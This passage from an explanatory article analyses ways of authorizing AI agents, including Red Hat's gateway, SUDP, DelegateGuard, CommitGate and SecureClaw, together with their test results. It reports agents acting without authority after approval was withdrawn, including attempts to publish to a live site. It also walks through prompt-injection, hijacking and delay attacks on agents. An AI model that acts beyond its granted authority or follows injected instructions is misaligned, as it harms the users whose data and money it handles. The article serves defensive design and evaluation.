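Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a supplied environment where a bad command could not damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than an owner would be. However, they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

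The experiment may also apply less to Hartman's broker, which asks people about fewer requests. In the same post, Anthropic reports that the approval rate for individual prompts had risen to 97%, while users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Users may have rejected many of these plans because they were poor, not because they were dangerous, but they seem to have read them.

Many users simply turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

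Hartman's approval screen shows more than a raw command. For the Slack request, an approver would see the agent's identity, the operation, the scope and the stated reason, but not the message. Once the approver agrees, the agent gets a token that lets it post any text, repeatedly, for a minute. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends tying the review to the exact action. For the Slack message, the broker would have to show the approver the full text and then either post it itself or check that the agent posts nothing else.

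## Red Hat's credential gateway: limiting each request to what user and agent may both do

A gateway can refuse some requests without relying on a human reviewer to notice that they are harmful. It allows only what both the user and the agent are permitted to do. Red Hat, which makes business software, built such a gateway as a demonstration. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) warns that the technology is still in development and not part of a supported product.

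### Two lists of permissions

The easiest way to let an agent work for someone is impersonation, in which the agent gets the user's own token and can do whatever the user can. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf, how much of “you” should it become?* (2026) rejects this because anyone who hijacks the agent gains all of the user's access, and because the log then shows only the user's name. In Red Hat's design the agent keeps its own identity and has its own list of permissions. For each request,

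effective permission = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions,

where ∩ is the intersection, meaning the items that both sets contain. A check against confused deputies asks only whether the user may reach the target. The intersection also keeps the agent away from things the user may reach but the agent was never meant to touch.

Permissions in the demonstration are departments. The table shows what each user can reach through each agent, apart from public documents.

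| User | summarizer-hr (HR) | summarizer-tech (finance, engineering) | reviewer-ops (engineering, admin) | reviewer-general (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (engineering, finance) | Nothing | Engineering, finance | Engineering | Engineering, finance |
| Bob (finance, admin) | Nothing | Finance | Admin | Finance, admin |
| Carol (HR) | HR | Nothing | Nothing | HR |

If Carol asks summarizer-tech to read a stored file, the gateway finds no overlap between their permissions ({HR} ∩ {finance, engineering} = ∅), so it returns an error and issues no credential. Access stays blocked regardless of how the request is worded or whether it contains an injection, as long as both permission lists are correct and the agent has no other route to the files.

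As the last column shows, the intersection for reviewer-general always equals the user's own access, because that agent has every department on its list. An attacker who hijacks it can therefore reach as much as under impersonation. An administrator who can't predict an agent's tasks may well create one like it, for the same reason that OpenClaw's owners leave the shell on.

Each list also limits the damage from a mistake in the other. If somebody accidentally adds HR to summarizer-tech's permissions, Carol's request will succeed but Alice's will still fail. Red Hat keeps the agents' permissions in one central policy, and a new agent has none until an administrator adds them, whatever its name suggests.

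### From a login to a temporary AWS credential

The gateway holds the master credentials, which include roles on AWS (Amazon's cloud platform), keys to a GitHub app and root passwords for databases. It acts when an agent sends a request, but the request must carry a token that names a user. A program called the policy engine computes which permissions the user and agent share, and it refuses any request without a user.

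Red Hat has so far built the connection to Amazon S3, a file storage service. When Alice asks summarizer-tech to summarise a report stored there, the process has six steps:

1. A proxy exchanges Alice's login token for a new one that names both her and summarizer-tech.
2. The agent presents the new token to the gateway, which verifies it.
3. The policy engine computes the intersection, {engineering, finance}.
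4. The gateway asks AWS for a temporary session under the gateway's own role, and attaches a session policy that allows only the engineering and finance folders.
5. AWS returns a credential that lasts 15 minutes in the demonstration, and the gateway passes it to the agent.
6. The agent reads the file directly from S3. AWS checks the session policy on this and every other request, and refuses anything outside the two folders.

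The rule didn't reduce access here, because Alice and the agent can access the same two departments. She wanted a summary of one report, but for 15 minutes the agent can read every engineering and finance file. The rule would have restricted Bob, who in the demonstration can open three of five documents himself but only two through summarizer-tech, which lacks admin access.

In the S3 example, the agent receives a working AWS credential, although the first post in the series describes agents as carrying no tokens. A thief could copy that credential and use it like one of Hartman's plain bearer tokens.

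### What AWS can check

Red Hat describes AWS as a backstop and claims, "A bug in our gateway can't grant more access than the session policy allows." This is true of a credential the gateway has already issued, because AWS grants a session only the permissions that both the role's policy and the session policy allow. A later fault in the gateway cannot widen those permissions.

But the gateway writes the session policy. AWS has no record of Alice's departments and can't tell a correct policy from a wrong one. To serve all three users, the gateway's role would need access to the folders of all four departments. Several faults could then give an agent too much:

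- The gateway confuses Carol with Alice. AWS faithfully enforces a policy for engineering and finance, on behalf of someone who should have neither.
- A programmer writes the folder pattern as "engineering*" without the slash, and it also matches a folder called "engineering-salaries".
- The gateway leaves out the session policy. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* treats the policy as optional, and without one the agent gets everything the role allows.

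AWS session policies can't add to a role's permissions, so if the gateway computes a policy wrongly, the agent gets at most what the role allows. An attacker who controls the gateway can get all of the role's permissions by requesting a session with no policy attached. When the gateway works correctly, the residual authority of an agent acting for Alice is smaller, but it still covers two whole departments.

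Even the narrow version of the claim has one exception. Administrators can attach rules to the storage itself, and if such a rule grants access to a particular session by name, AWS does not apply the session policy to that grant. Somebody would have to write this rule on purpose, so the case is probably rare. Storage rules can also make the system safer, because an explicit denial overrides every permission. A rule that denies the gateway's role access to the HR folder would still block access if the gateway failed to attach the session policy, though Carol could no longer use the gateway for HR files.

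AWS also caps the text of a session policy at 2,048 characters. An entry for a folder like "data/engineering" takes about 34 characters with punctuation, and the rest of a simple policy takes about 95, so the policy has room for about 57 such entries. If a task needs 200 separate files from a large folder, the gateway can't list them all and may have to allow the whole folder.

Red Hat plans to use GitHub tokens limited to certain repositories and temporary database users with restricted rights, so GitHub and the database can enforce the limits themselves. Slack's scopes are too broad for this, so the gateway would have to filter the calls, and a bug in the filter could expose anything its Slack credential covers. Red Hat sensibly recommends starting with services that can themselves limit each request to what both the user and the agent may do.

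### When agents pass work to other agents

An agent may hand part of a task to a second agent that has permissions the first one lacks. Suppose Bob gives a task to summarizer-tech, which passes it to reviewer-ops. A gateway that checked only Bob's and reviewer-ops's permissions would allow access to admin files. A hijacked summarizer-tech, which has no admin access, could then reach those files through reviewer-ops.

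Red Hat prevents this by including everyone in the chain:

{finance, admin} ∩ {finance, engineering} ∩ {engineering, admin} = ∅

The token records the chain by nesting one identity inside another, so an investigator can also see who passed the task to whom. Adding an agent to the chain can only reduce the permissions available. But a long chain may leave too few permissions to complete the task, and an administrator may respond by adding more to the lists.

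*Delegation Without Trust*, by two researchers at the security company VotalAI, tests a broker that can narrow permission further, to a single sub-task. At each hop in the delegation chain, the broker issues a new short-lived token that can add restrictions but cannot remove any. It binds the token to one workload (a running program with a verified identity), so a stolen copy should not work anywhere else. Every tool call goes through the broker, and revoking a token also revokes all tokens derived from it.

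The researchers compared the broker with a common default, in which agents pass along the same broad token. All four of their test attacks succeeded against the default and failed against the broker. Another 11 attacks targeted the broker's design, for example by stripping out a restriction, and these also failed. The broker accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. The researchers also generated 2,000 random delegation scenarios in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions under the default and an average of 1.5 with the broker.

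The 1.5 is the average size of the sub-tasks the researchers assigned. It confirms that the broker enforces its grants, but an agent that has to answer a mailbox needs a much larger grant. The forgery result is also weaker than it looks, since random or altered tokens should fail against almost any working signature check. In another attack, which succeeded, someone who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use a stolen token, so the binding is only as reliable as the system that verifies identities.

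*Delegation Without Trust* lists the confused deputy among the attacks the broker blocks, but the broker can block such misuse only when it falls outside the delegated task. The tests used no live language model, and VotalAI sells a related product.

### Permissions tied to a purpose

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, restrict where data may go as well as what an agent may do. They write a grant as

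G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩.

The holder h may act only for purpose p, on data with the labels in L, using the operations in O, and may send data only to the destinations in S. The number d limits further delegation, and r records whether someone has revoked the grant. An agent that delegates can narrow the grant it passes on but never widen it. Once a user cancels a task, every grant derived from it stops working, including one held by a worker that resumes after the cancellation.

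In one example, an agent summarises a confidential contract and delegates the formatting to a worker, which may transform the text and send it to the user. The contract contains a malicious instruction to send the contents to an outside address first. If the worker tries to obey, a monitor outside the language model refuses the call because the address is not in S. The worker also cannot create a helper with access to that address.

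The purpose is a text label, such as "contract.summarize/format", and the monitor only checks that it falls under the purpose in the grant. DelegateGuard does not check whether the action really serves that purpose, a question Siu and colleagues assign to their oracle H_a.

The main benchmark has 45 attacks, which combine five office workflows, three places to hide an injection and three kinds of violation. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of them, respectively, and the monitor blocked every attempt. Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that each attack involved a request outside the grant, so any correct monitor would have blocked it.

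A second experiment let Qwen2.5-7B exchange messages with other agents and try again after a refusal. Without restrictions, 38 of 45 attacked runs leaked data (84%). With DelegateGuard, 9 of 45 leaked data (20%), and all 45 harmless runs finished their task. The attacked runs were split equally among five workflows, nine runs each, and all nine leaks came from code review, where the agent's job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. The attacker therefore succeeded in every code review run and in none of the others, so the 20% depends mostly on how many of the chosen workflows publish something.

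Their Proposition 1 explains why. Any monitor that ignores the content and volume of messages must allow a harmless message to a permitted destination, even one the attacker can see. It must then also allow a message containing a secret, because the two messages can have the same holder, purpose, labels, operation and destination. The same argument applies to a support agent's reply when the customer is the attacker.

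In a separate test of complete workflows with scripted agents, a monitor that blocked any message containing the secret stopped all the leaks but let only 20% of harmless tasks finish. A plain list of permitted destinations did as well as DelegateGuard in that test. Both had a 20% leak rate and blocked no harmless tasks. DelegateGuard did better than the list in ten other cases, allowing none of them while the list allowed them all. In five of these, a worker acted after the user had cancelled, and in the other five it sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

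All of this depends on the grant that starts the chain. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside address to that grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Red Hat's gateway depends on its first grant in the same way, because AWS enforces whatever session policy it receives.

### Frameworks that check the tool but not the call

Most developers build agents on an existing framework, so its default checks matter. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the agent may use a tool with the specific values in a call, such as the account or amount.

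Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the difference on a simulated shop, using a fixed tool call in place of a hijacked model's output. The call was meant to change the shop's payout account to the attacker's, and LangChain's default code executed it. The same call failed after Mellafe Zuvic added ScopeGate, which checks the account against the operator's list, enforces a payment limit and blocks any tool the policy doesn't mention.

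None of the 48 methods tested for bypassing ScopeGate worked, including the use of look-alike characters in an account name. An attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal made 29 unauthorised attempts over 40 rounds, also without success. However, testing had exposed a fault in an early version, which accepted NaN ("not a number") as a payment amount. Checking whether NaN is greater than a number always returns false, so the payment ceiling did not block it. A program that writes session policies could contain an equally small mistake.

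*Delegation Without Trust* reaches a similar conclusion about LangGraph and two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, the three frameworks provide none of the eight protections the researchers looked for, which include narrower permissions at each hop. The authorization standard for MCP provides some, for example by tying each token to one server, but it does not require an agent to narrow the permissions it passes on.

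Neither audit found a flaw in the usual sense, because the frameworks do not claim to be authorization systems and developers can add the missing checks. Many developers probably don't add them. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools with no authentication. A server that doesn't authenticate its callers cannot work out which permissions the user and the agent share.

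### When user and agent both have the permission

The intersection removes excess permissions but does not prevent misuse of a permission that both the user and the agent hold. In a phishing exercise at Anthropic, for example, Claude obeyed a deceived employee's prompt in 24 of 25 runs. The employee was authorized to take every step in the prompt, and the agent was able to take them on the employee's machine. If the user's and agent's permission lists had both matched that access, the intersection would have included every step.

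Anthropic explains that its model's defences are designed to detect actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had typed the request. It adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. All 25 runs used one prompt, so the 96% applies to that prompt and not to deceived users in general, though a real attacker would have needed only one success.

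Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked: keeping the sensitive files out of its reach and blocking the outgoing connection. In Red Hat's terms, both measures remove permissions from the agent's list, so the harmful operation is no longer something both the user and the agent may do. An administrator can remove in advance any permission the agent's work never requires. But Alice's agent needs access to the finance reports it summarises, so someone who deceives Alice can still get the agent to misuse them.

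The rule also tests each request separately. Surapani and colleagues list limits on aggregation, or what an agent can accumulate through many permitted actions, as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. If the two departments have 10,000 files, Alice's agent may read any of them, and the rule doesn't stop it from reading all of them before the credential expires. The gateway can't count the reads, just as Hartman's broker can't count calls made with a minted token. The gateway could write a session policy that covers only the report Alice asked about, but it would first need a reliable way to identify that report.

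## Secret-Use Delegation Protocol: permission for one exact operation

Red Hat's gateway gives Alice's agent access to two whole departments because it can't determine which report she wants. A gateway could instead ask her to sign the agent's written request for one operation, then use the credential only for that operation. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol.

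### The power to do it again

Most agent software authorises an agent by giving it a secret. An agent that needs to push code to GitHub only once still gets a token that lets it, or anyone who hijacks it, push repeatedly. Yu and colleagues ask how an untrusted agent could trigger an operation the user has authorised without gaining the power to trigger it again.

Let E be the target service and O_E the set of operations it offers. A secret s is authority-bearing material at E if anyone who holds it, or something derived from it that E accepts, can perform operations in O_E under the authority of the person who enrolled s. Passwords, API keys and minted tokens all qualify. Reusable authority is the ability to cause more than one operation at E by holding such material. By this definition, even Hartman's 60-second token is reusable authority.

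The protocol therefore keeps the secret in a gateway called the custodian. To solve the problem, a design needs four properties. Every execution must trace back to a user approval, match the approved operation, and stay within the limits the user signed. A hijacked agent must also be unable to expose the secret. Three further properties concern theft of the custodian's storage, theft from its memory, and the damage an old stolen key can do after the secrets change.

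### A passkey that approves and unlocks

The user authorises an operation

o = (act, bind, valid).

The first part, act, specifies the kind of action, the credential to use and the details of the call. The second, bind, specifies who may carry out the action and, if the secret must move to another system, who may receive it. The third, valid, sets an expiry time and the number of times the operation may run.

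The custodian keeps the user's credentials in one encrypted store. The key that opens the store comes from the user's passkey, which is a login key in the hardware of a phone or computer. The user unlocks the passkey with, for example, a fingerprint. The custodian doesn't keep the store's key, so a thief who copies the store cannot read it.

Suppose the support agent wants to send a reply to a customer:

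1. The agent makes its usual call to the mail provider, with a placeholder where the credential would go. The software at the boundary turns the call into o, which includes a hash of the message (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does).
2. The custodian creates a random number r that works once and expires within minutes, and sends o and r to the user's device.
3. The device displays o. If the user agrees, the passkey signs β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where H is a hash function, ‖ joins the items and the label marks what the signature is for. In the same step, the passkey supplies the material for the key to the store.
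4. The device sends the signature and the key to the custodian, encrypted so that the agent cannot read them.
5. The custodian crosses r off its list, checks the expiry time, recomputes β from the o it received and verifies the signature.
6. It opens the store, uses the mailbox token to send the message, and returns the result to the agent.

An agent that submits the same approval again fails at step 5, because r is no longer on the list. The custodian crosses r off even if a later check fails. If the agent changes the recipient or the text after the user has signed, H(o) changes and the signature no longer matches. Hartman's broker doesn't tie its approval to the text in this way.

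Combining approval and unlocking in one step also limits what the custodian can do by itself. Unlike an attacker inside Hartman's delivery component, an attacker who takes over an idle SUDP custodian has to wait until the user approves something.

### A proof, and a timing without a person

Yu and colleagues prove that SUDP has the four required properties against an attacker who controls the agent and the network. The attacker's chance of getting the custodian to accept an operation the user did not sign, or to accept the same r twice, is at most

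N·ε_sig + ε_cr + q²/2^λ.

Here N is the number of passkeys, ε_sig the chance of forging a signature, ε_cr the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash, q the number of requests and λ the length of r in bits. For a million requests and a 128-bit r, the last term is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Attackers are therefore much more likely to succeed where an assumption fails than by breaking the cryptography.

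The proof assumes that the custodian runs honest code and keeps an accurate list of used numbers, and that the user's device displays o faithfully. It also assumes that o contains every detail that affects what the operation is allowed to do, which somebody has to ensure for each service. If the programmer who describes email operations forgets the blind-copy field, a hijacked agent can add an outside address that the user never sees, and the signature will still verify.

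SUDP satisfies six of the seven properties, on the further condition that the target service lets users replace and cancel old secrets. The remaining property, keeping the custodian's memory secret while it uses a credential, requires special hardware. Yu and colleagues give pen-and-paper proofs and leave machine-checking to future work.

A call through the protocol's reference implementation took 1.21 milliseconds on average, against 0.45 for a direct call with a token. All parties ran on one machine and software simulated the passkey, so the figure excludes network delay and the time a person takes to approve. A user who takes 10 seconds to read and approve a request adds more than 8,000 times the measured time. The paper leaves open how much of a burden approval would be in realistic work.

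### CapSeal: limits on the call, not one approval per call

CapSeal, the local broker by Jin and colleagues, asks a person less often. The agent opens a session and requests a capability, and a policy engine grants it, refuses it or requires extra approval. For a web request, the capability fixes the method, the host, the path and the permitted structure of the body, and the broker adds the API key. For SSH, which runs commands on another machine, the capability fixes the host, the user, the start of the command and the number of arguments. It also fixes the server's expected key, so the connection fails if an attacker redirects it to another machine.

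Each call carries a rising sequence number, a one-time number and a timestamp, so nobody can replay a captured call. But CapSeal doesn't require a new decision for each call, so the agent can make new calls under the same capability until the capability expires or reaches its quota. Checking a request's structure also doesn't restrict the free text inside it. One capability in the paper allows requests to a chat model, and a correctly formed request can contain anything the agent has read.

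Jin and colleagues built a CapSeal prototype and ran it against real web and SSH servers on a local machine. When prompts tried to extract an API key, two comparison systems that gave the agent direct access leaked it in every trial, and CapSeal never did. The misuse test can't show that CapSeal prevented anything, because no system allowed an action outside its scope, not even the two comparison systems. Mediation added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 to an SSH command.

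Other parts of the work were only planned. The prototype has no hardware protection for its secrets, and nobody tested it with SSH on remote machines. The paper describes an experiment with poisoned tool descriptions but reports no results.

### Agent Authenticator: hardware keys and signed mandates

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) proposes a design that replaces shared secrets with signing keys. A separate program creates one key for each agent and service inside secure hardware, and the keys never leave that hardware. The user signs a mandate with a passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, an expiry time, and the actions that need fresh approval.

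Routine calls need only the mandate. For a high-risk action, the user's phone displays the action and signs it. The software that manages the network connection supplies the service's address, so a hijacked agent cannot get a signature for an attacker's site by supplying a different address.

The main practical difference from SUDP is that the target service must verify these signatures, whereas SUDP works with the credentials a service already accepts. For services that do not support the new keys, Ganesan falls back on ordinary tokens that a broker keeps away from the model.

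According to the paper, the design would block three of five real incidents and contain the other two. One of the three was a worm that stole publishing tokens and used them to spread through software packages. The design would stop it by requiring a person to approve every publication. The same rule might have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM if the release process had required a passkey instead of a token.

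"Contained" is a weaker claim. In one of those two incidents, a malicious message in a public code repository made an agent publish the contents of private ones. A mandate would limit the agent to named repositories, but if the mandate includes both a public and a private repository, a hijacked agent may still copy private contents into the public one. All five outcomes are Ganesan's judgements, since nobody has built the full system or measured how carefully people read its approval requests.

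### A payment for a cancelled order

A signature records what the user wanted when signing. Suppose an agent that buys office furniture asks at 10:00 to pay a supplier €480 for order 731, and the user signs an approval valid for 15 minutes. At 10:04 a colleague cancels the order. At 10:05 the approval reaches the custodian, which finds a valid signature, an unused r and an unexpired approval for the same amount and account. The custodian therefore pays for the cancelled order.

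A hijacked agent can cause the delay deliberately, because SUDP allows the agent to carry the encrypted approval from the user's device to the custodian and so to choose when to deliver it. A shorter expiry time reduces the delay, but the order can still be cancelled during it.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes checking permission in the same step that makes the effect permanent. The service's policy must list the facts on which an approval depends, here that order 731 is open. At the moment of payment, at least one complete justification must pass every check. Its approval must still be live, the listed facts must be current, and the request must match what the user approved. Any earlier steps must be complete, and the part of the workflow that sent the request must not have been cancelled.

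One justification has to pass all the checks. If J stands for a justification and k for a check, the rule is

∃J ∀k: J passes k, and not ∀k ∃J: J passes k.

The weaker rule on the right allows evidence to be pooled. Suppose the colleague changes order 731 instead of cancelling it. Approval A was for the original order, and nobody has withdrawn it. A manager gave approval B for the changed order, then withdrew it.

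| Check | Approval A | Approval B | If the gateway checks each fact separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the approval live? | Yes | No | Passes because of A |
| Does it cover the current order? | No | Yes | Passes because of B |

Every fact in the last column is true, but nobody has a live approval for the current order. CommitGate, the gateway in the paper, prevents this by requiring each piece of evidence to be labeled with the justification it belongs to. Santos-Grueiro found pooling only in constructed cases, so it may be rare in practice.

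If one database holds both orders and payments, it can check the order and record the payment in a single transaction, so no cancellation can come in between. When two services hold them, CommitGate uses a reservation. The service that holds the approval issues a single-use reservation for the exact payment, and the paying service uses it up in the same transaction as the payment. If the approval is withdrawn after the reservation is issued, the withdrawal has no effect until the reservation expires.

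Most banks presumably don't accept such reservations. The custodian could still check the order's status with the order system just before it pays. If 1% of orders are cancelled per hour, at random times, a five-minute gap between the check and the payment would affect about 8 payments in 10,000, and a 50-millisecond gap about one in 7 million. An attacker who can time the cancellation may succeed more often than these averages suggest.

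### What agents did when permission changed

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about approvals in three agent products. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval didn't cover. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw ran an approved script whose content had since been rewritten. The advisories show that these failures happen in real products, but 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the failures are.

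A separate experiment gave five models 18 office and software tasks. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows how often each model then completed the task without authority when the service had no protection in place.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
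|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. The three stronger models nearly always stopped when they received a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked the status tool. Without a signal, the agent often could not discover the withdrawal, so the first column partly measures missing information rather than disobedience. Even a model that checks can miss a withdrawal that comes just after it checks.

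Services that checked permission at the moment of effect allowed no unauthorised changes, which follows from the design because the service and the scoring used the same rule. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In coding tasks, the three stronger models made 12 attempts to publish to a live site after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. All 12 succeeded when the service checked only the state of the code, and none did when it also checked the approval. In a matching set of 12 runs with the approval check, the agents published to a separately approved test site in 11, as their instructions allowed, and stopped in the other.

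A complete request took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, and CommitGate added less than one millisecond on average compared with a simpler authorisation check.

These results depend on a policy that lists the right facts. If the furniture policy omits the order's status, the payment goes through as before. If it lists too much, legitimate work fails. In one test, an approval depended on the whole record of a support ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read blocked its write.

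### More decisions, or broader ones

If a support agent sends 200 replies a day and a worker needs 20 seconds to approve each, the worker spends about 67 minutes a day on approvals. Replies to customers who write at night wait until morning. Someone who bought the agent to save time will look for a way to approve less often, and SUDP offers two ways to do that.

A user can sign a list of operations at once. The agent still can't change any of them, so a batch of 20 payments permits exactly those 20. But the user will probably read each one less carefully, and the later payments may be out of date by the time they run. Santos-Grueiro observed an outdated approval in a batch of two with LangChain. All five models grouped two changes that a person had approved for the same version of a ticket. The first change created a new version, which invalidated the second approval, but LangChain made the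 second change anyway in all five cases.

A strict check rejects the second change, and someone has to approve it again. When 16 processes tried to change one record at the same time, each with an approval tied to the record's current version, only one succeeded. The other 15 needed new approvals.

The user can also sign a standing grant, which allows an operation any number of times until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest this for low-risk work such as reading an inbox, and for the agent's calls to its own language model. All the formal properties still hold, because the "operation" is now the broad permission the user signed. The agent still doesn't gain reusable authority as the paper defines it, because it holds nothing the target service accepts.

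In practice, attackers regain much of the power the protocol is meant to remove. A hijacked agent can ask the custodian repeatedly, and at 10 requests a second, an eight-hour grant allows 288,000 operations. The custodian must also keep the key to the store for those eight hours, so an attacker who breaks in no longer has to wait for the user. Reading an inbox is also risky because messages can contain injected text.

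Limiting the number of uses helps. If the agent normally reads 50 emails in a morning, the user can sign a grant for 50 reads instead of an unlimited one. Payments and deletions are rarer and do more damage, so individual approval is more practical for them. Ganesan's mandates similarly separate routine actions from high-risk ones, but someone has to decide in advance which actions are high-risk.

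### The custodian, the screen and the user

Approving one operation exposes every secret in the store to the custodian, because the key from the passkey opens the whole store. An attacker who controls the custodian when a user approves a harmless email can therefore read them all. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol cannot prevent theft from a compromised custodian, and recommend running the custodian in hardware that isolates its memory. Separate stores for the mailbox and the bank account would also limit what each approval exposes, but the user would have more keys to manage.

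The result can carry authority too. If the user approves an operation that creates a new access token, and the custodian returns the token to the agent, the agent can use it repeatedly. The custodian would have to withhold such results, so someone must recognise them in advance.

The user also depends on the device's screen. The protocol requires the device to display every part of o, but o may contain only a hash of a long message. Displaying the hash would technically satisfy this rule, but the user couldn't read the message from it. The device needs to receive the full message, compute the hash itself, and display the message. Malware on the device could still display one payment and have the passkey sign another.

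Even when the display is correct, the user still has to judge whether the request is wise. The employee in Anthropic's phishing exercise would probably have signed the harmful steps. Similarly, if a forged invoice has a plausible amount, the user may see the fraudulent account number and approve it. SUDP would then allow the payment exactly as signed, but only once.

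## SecureClaw and GatewayBench: how much usefulness restrictions cost

The SUDP tests measured how long a request takes, but not how much of its work an agent still finishes under such control. Two studies from 2026, SecureClaw and GatewayBench, count both finished tasks and successful attacks. SecureClaw is a research design that limits what an agent can read and do. GatewayBench compares seven widely used gateways, some of which hide tools until the agent looks for them.

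### Paying an invoice through SecureClaw

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) assumes that an attacker may control the whole agent program, including the model. Even then, the agent should be unable to take actions the policy forbids and should never hold most of the sensitive text it works on. Trusted software between the agent and the target services enforces both limits. Ma and Schmid use "gateway" only for the part that reads data and call the part that acts an "executor", but together the two parts do the work of a single gateway.

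Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a $100 invoice that a supplier has sent by email:

1. The agent asks for the email. The read gateway fetches it, puts the sensitive values in a protected store, and gives the agent reference names instead, such as EMAIL_REF_3 for the sender's address. It adds a short summary so that the agent can plan.
2. The agent proposes a payment of $100 to the account behind one of the reference names.
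3. In the preview, the read gateway writes the request in a fixed format, computes a code from it with a secret key, and asks a policy engine for a decision. If the policy allows the payment, the agent gets an authorisation that contains the code, expires soon and works once.
4. The agent sends the request and the authorisation to the executor. The executor computes the code again from the request it has received and checks that the two codes match. It also checks the time, whether anyone has used the authorisation before, and any user confirmation that the policy demands.
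5. The executor replaces the reference name with the real account number and commits the payment.

A hijacked agent that changes the amount to $10,000 after the preview fails at step 4, because the codes no longer match. But it could ask for $10,000 from the start. In SUDP, a person would see that request. Here, a person sees it only if the policy calls for confirmation. Otherwise, the policy alone has to rule out wrong amounts and recipients.

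| Component | Sensitive text it holds | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Reference names and summaries | Can only propose actions |
| Read gateway | The raw data it fetches | Prepares requests for authorisation |
| Store | All the protected values | None |
| Policy engine | The details it needs for a decision | Authorises actions |
| Executor | The values that each action needs | Carries out every action |

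An attacker who takes over the executor can act without authorisation and may read the values it inserts. One who controls the read gateway can see everything it fetches. SecureClaw therefore moves trust out of the agent and into these components. Poisoned code in them, like the code that attackers put into LiteLLM, would get past the checks.

The agent does see some plaintext in the summaries. Fixed rules limit a summary to eight items per list and 512 characters per text field. Ma and Schmid tested the rules on 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one sensitive place, and the summaries revealed the difference in 35 pairs. The rules hid well-formed email addresses and account numbers, but the summaries always revealed a difference in the subject line or the first 512 characters of a message. In the support mailbox, an order history near the top of an email would reach the agent as readable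 text. An injected instruction there could also reach the agent, unless it carried one of the markers that the rules strip out.

### Three benchmarks and an old model

Ma and Schmid ran SecureClaw on three public benchmarks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes 97 office, travel and banking tasks and hides attackers' instructions in the data the agent reads, which gives 629 combinations of task and attack. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) checks whether private data spreads further than a task requires, in final answers, messages between cooperating agents and their shared memory. *Agent Security Bench* (ASB; Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an attacker can get an agent to use a malicious tool in ten settings, such as finance or online shopping.

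The main runs used GPT-4o-mini in its version of July 2024, which is old for a study published in 2026.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks finished under attack | Tasks finished without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 of 629 (0.64%) | 56.6% | 60.8% |
| AgentLeak | 16 of 496 (3.23%) | 74.6% | 77.0% |
| ASB | 0 of 2,000 | 88.9% | Every run contained an attack |

Ma and Schmid compared these results with those of an undefended agent and three other defences, using the same model, tasks and scoring. IPIGuard and DRIFT make the agent's planning more robust from inside the agent program, while Faramesh checks actions from outside it. DRIFT did fairly well on AgentDojo, where 15 of 629 attacks succeeded, but 87.75% of attacks succeeded on ASB and data leaked in 72% of the AgentLeak scenarios. Faramesh blocked the ASB attacks as well as SecureClaw did, but the agent finished only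 3.7% of the tasks. Ma and Schmid supplied the policies that Faramesh enforced, so a careful operator might do much better with it.

When SecureClaw blocks an action, it suggests a safe next step so the agent can return to the user's task. On a sample of 50 ASB tasks, these suggestions raised the share of finished tasks from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded with or without them.

Restrictions can even make an agent more useful when someone is attacking it. With no defence, Claude Sonnet 4 finished 31.0% of the ASB tasks, and 49.8% of the attacks succeeded. With SecureClaw, it finished 90.0% of the tasks, and no attacks succeeded. The undefended agent presumably finished fewer tasks because the attacks diverted it from the user's work.

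### What the last few attacks cost to stop

AgentDojo shows the effect on usefulness more clearly because it includes ordinary tasks without an attack. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that SecureClaw loses some usefulness there. They also ran two other defences, Progent and CaMeL, on the same tasks through adapters. Progent checks each tool call against a policy, and CaMeL tracks the flow of data from the user's request.

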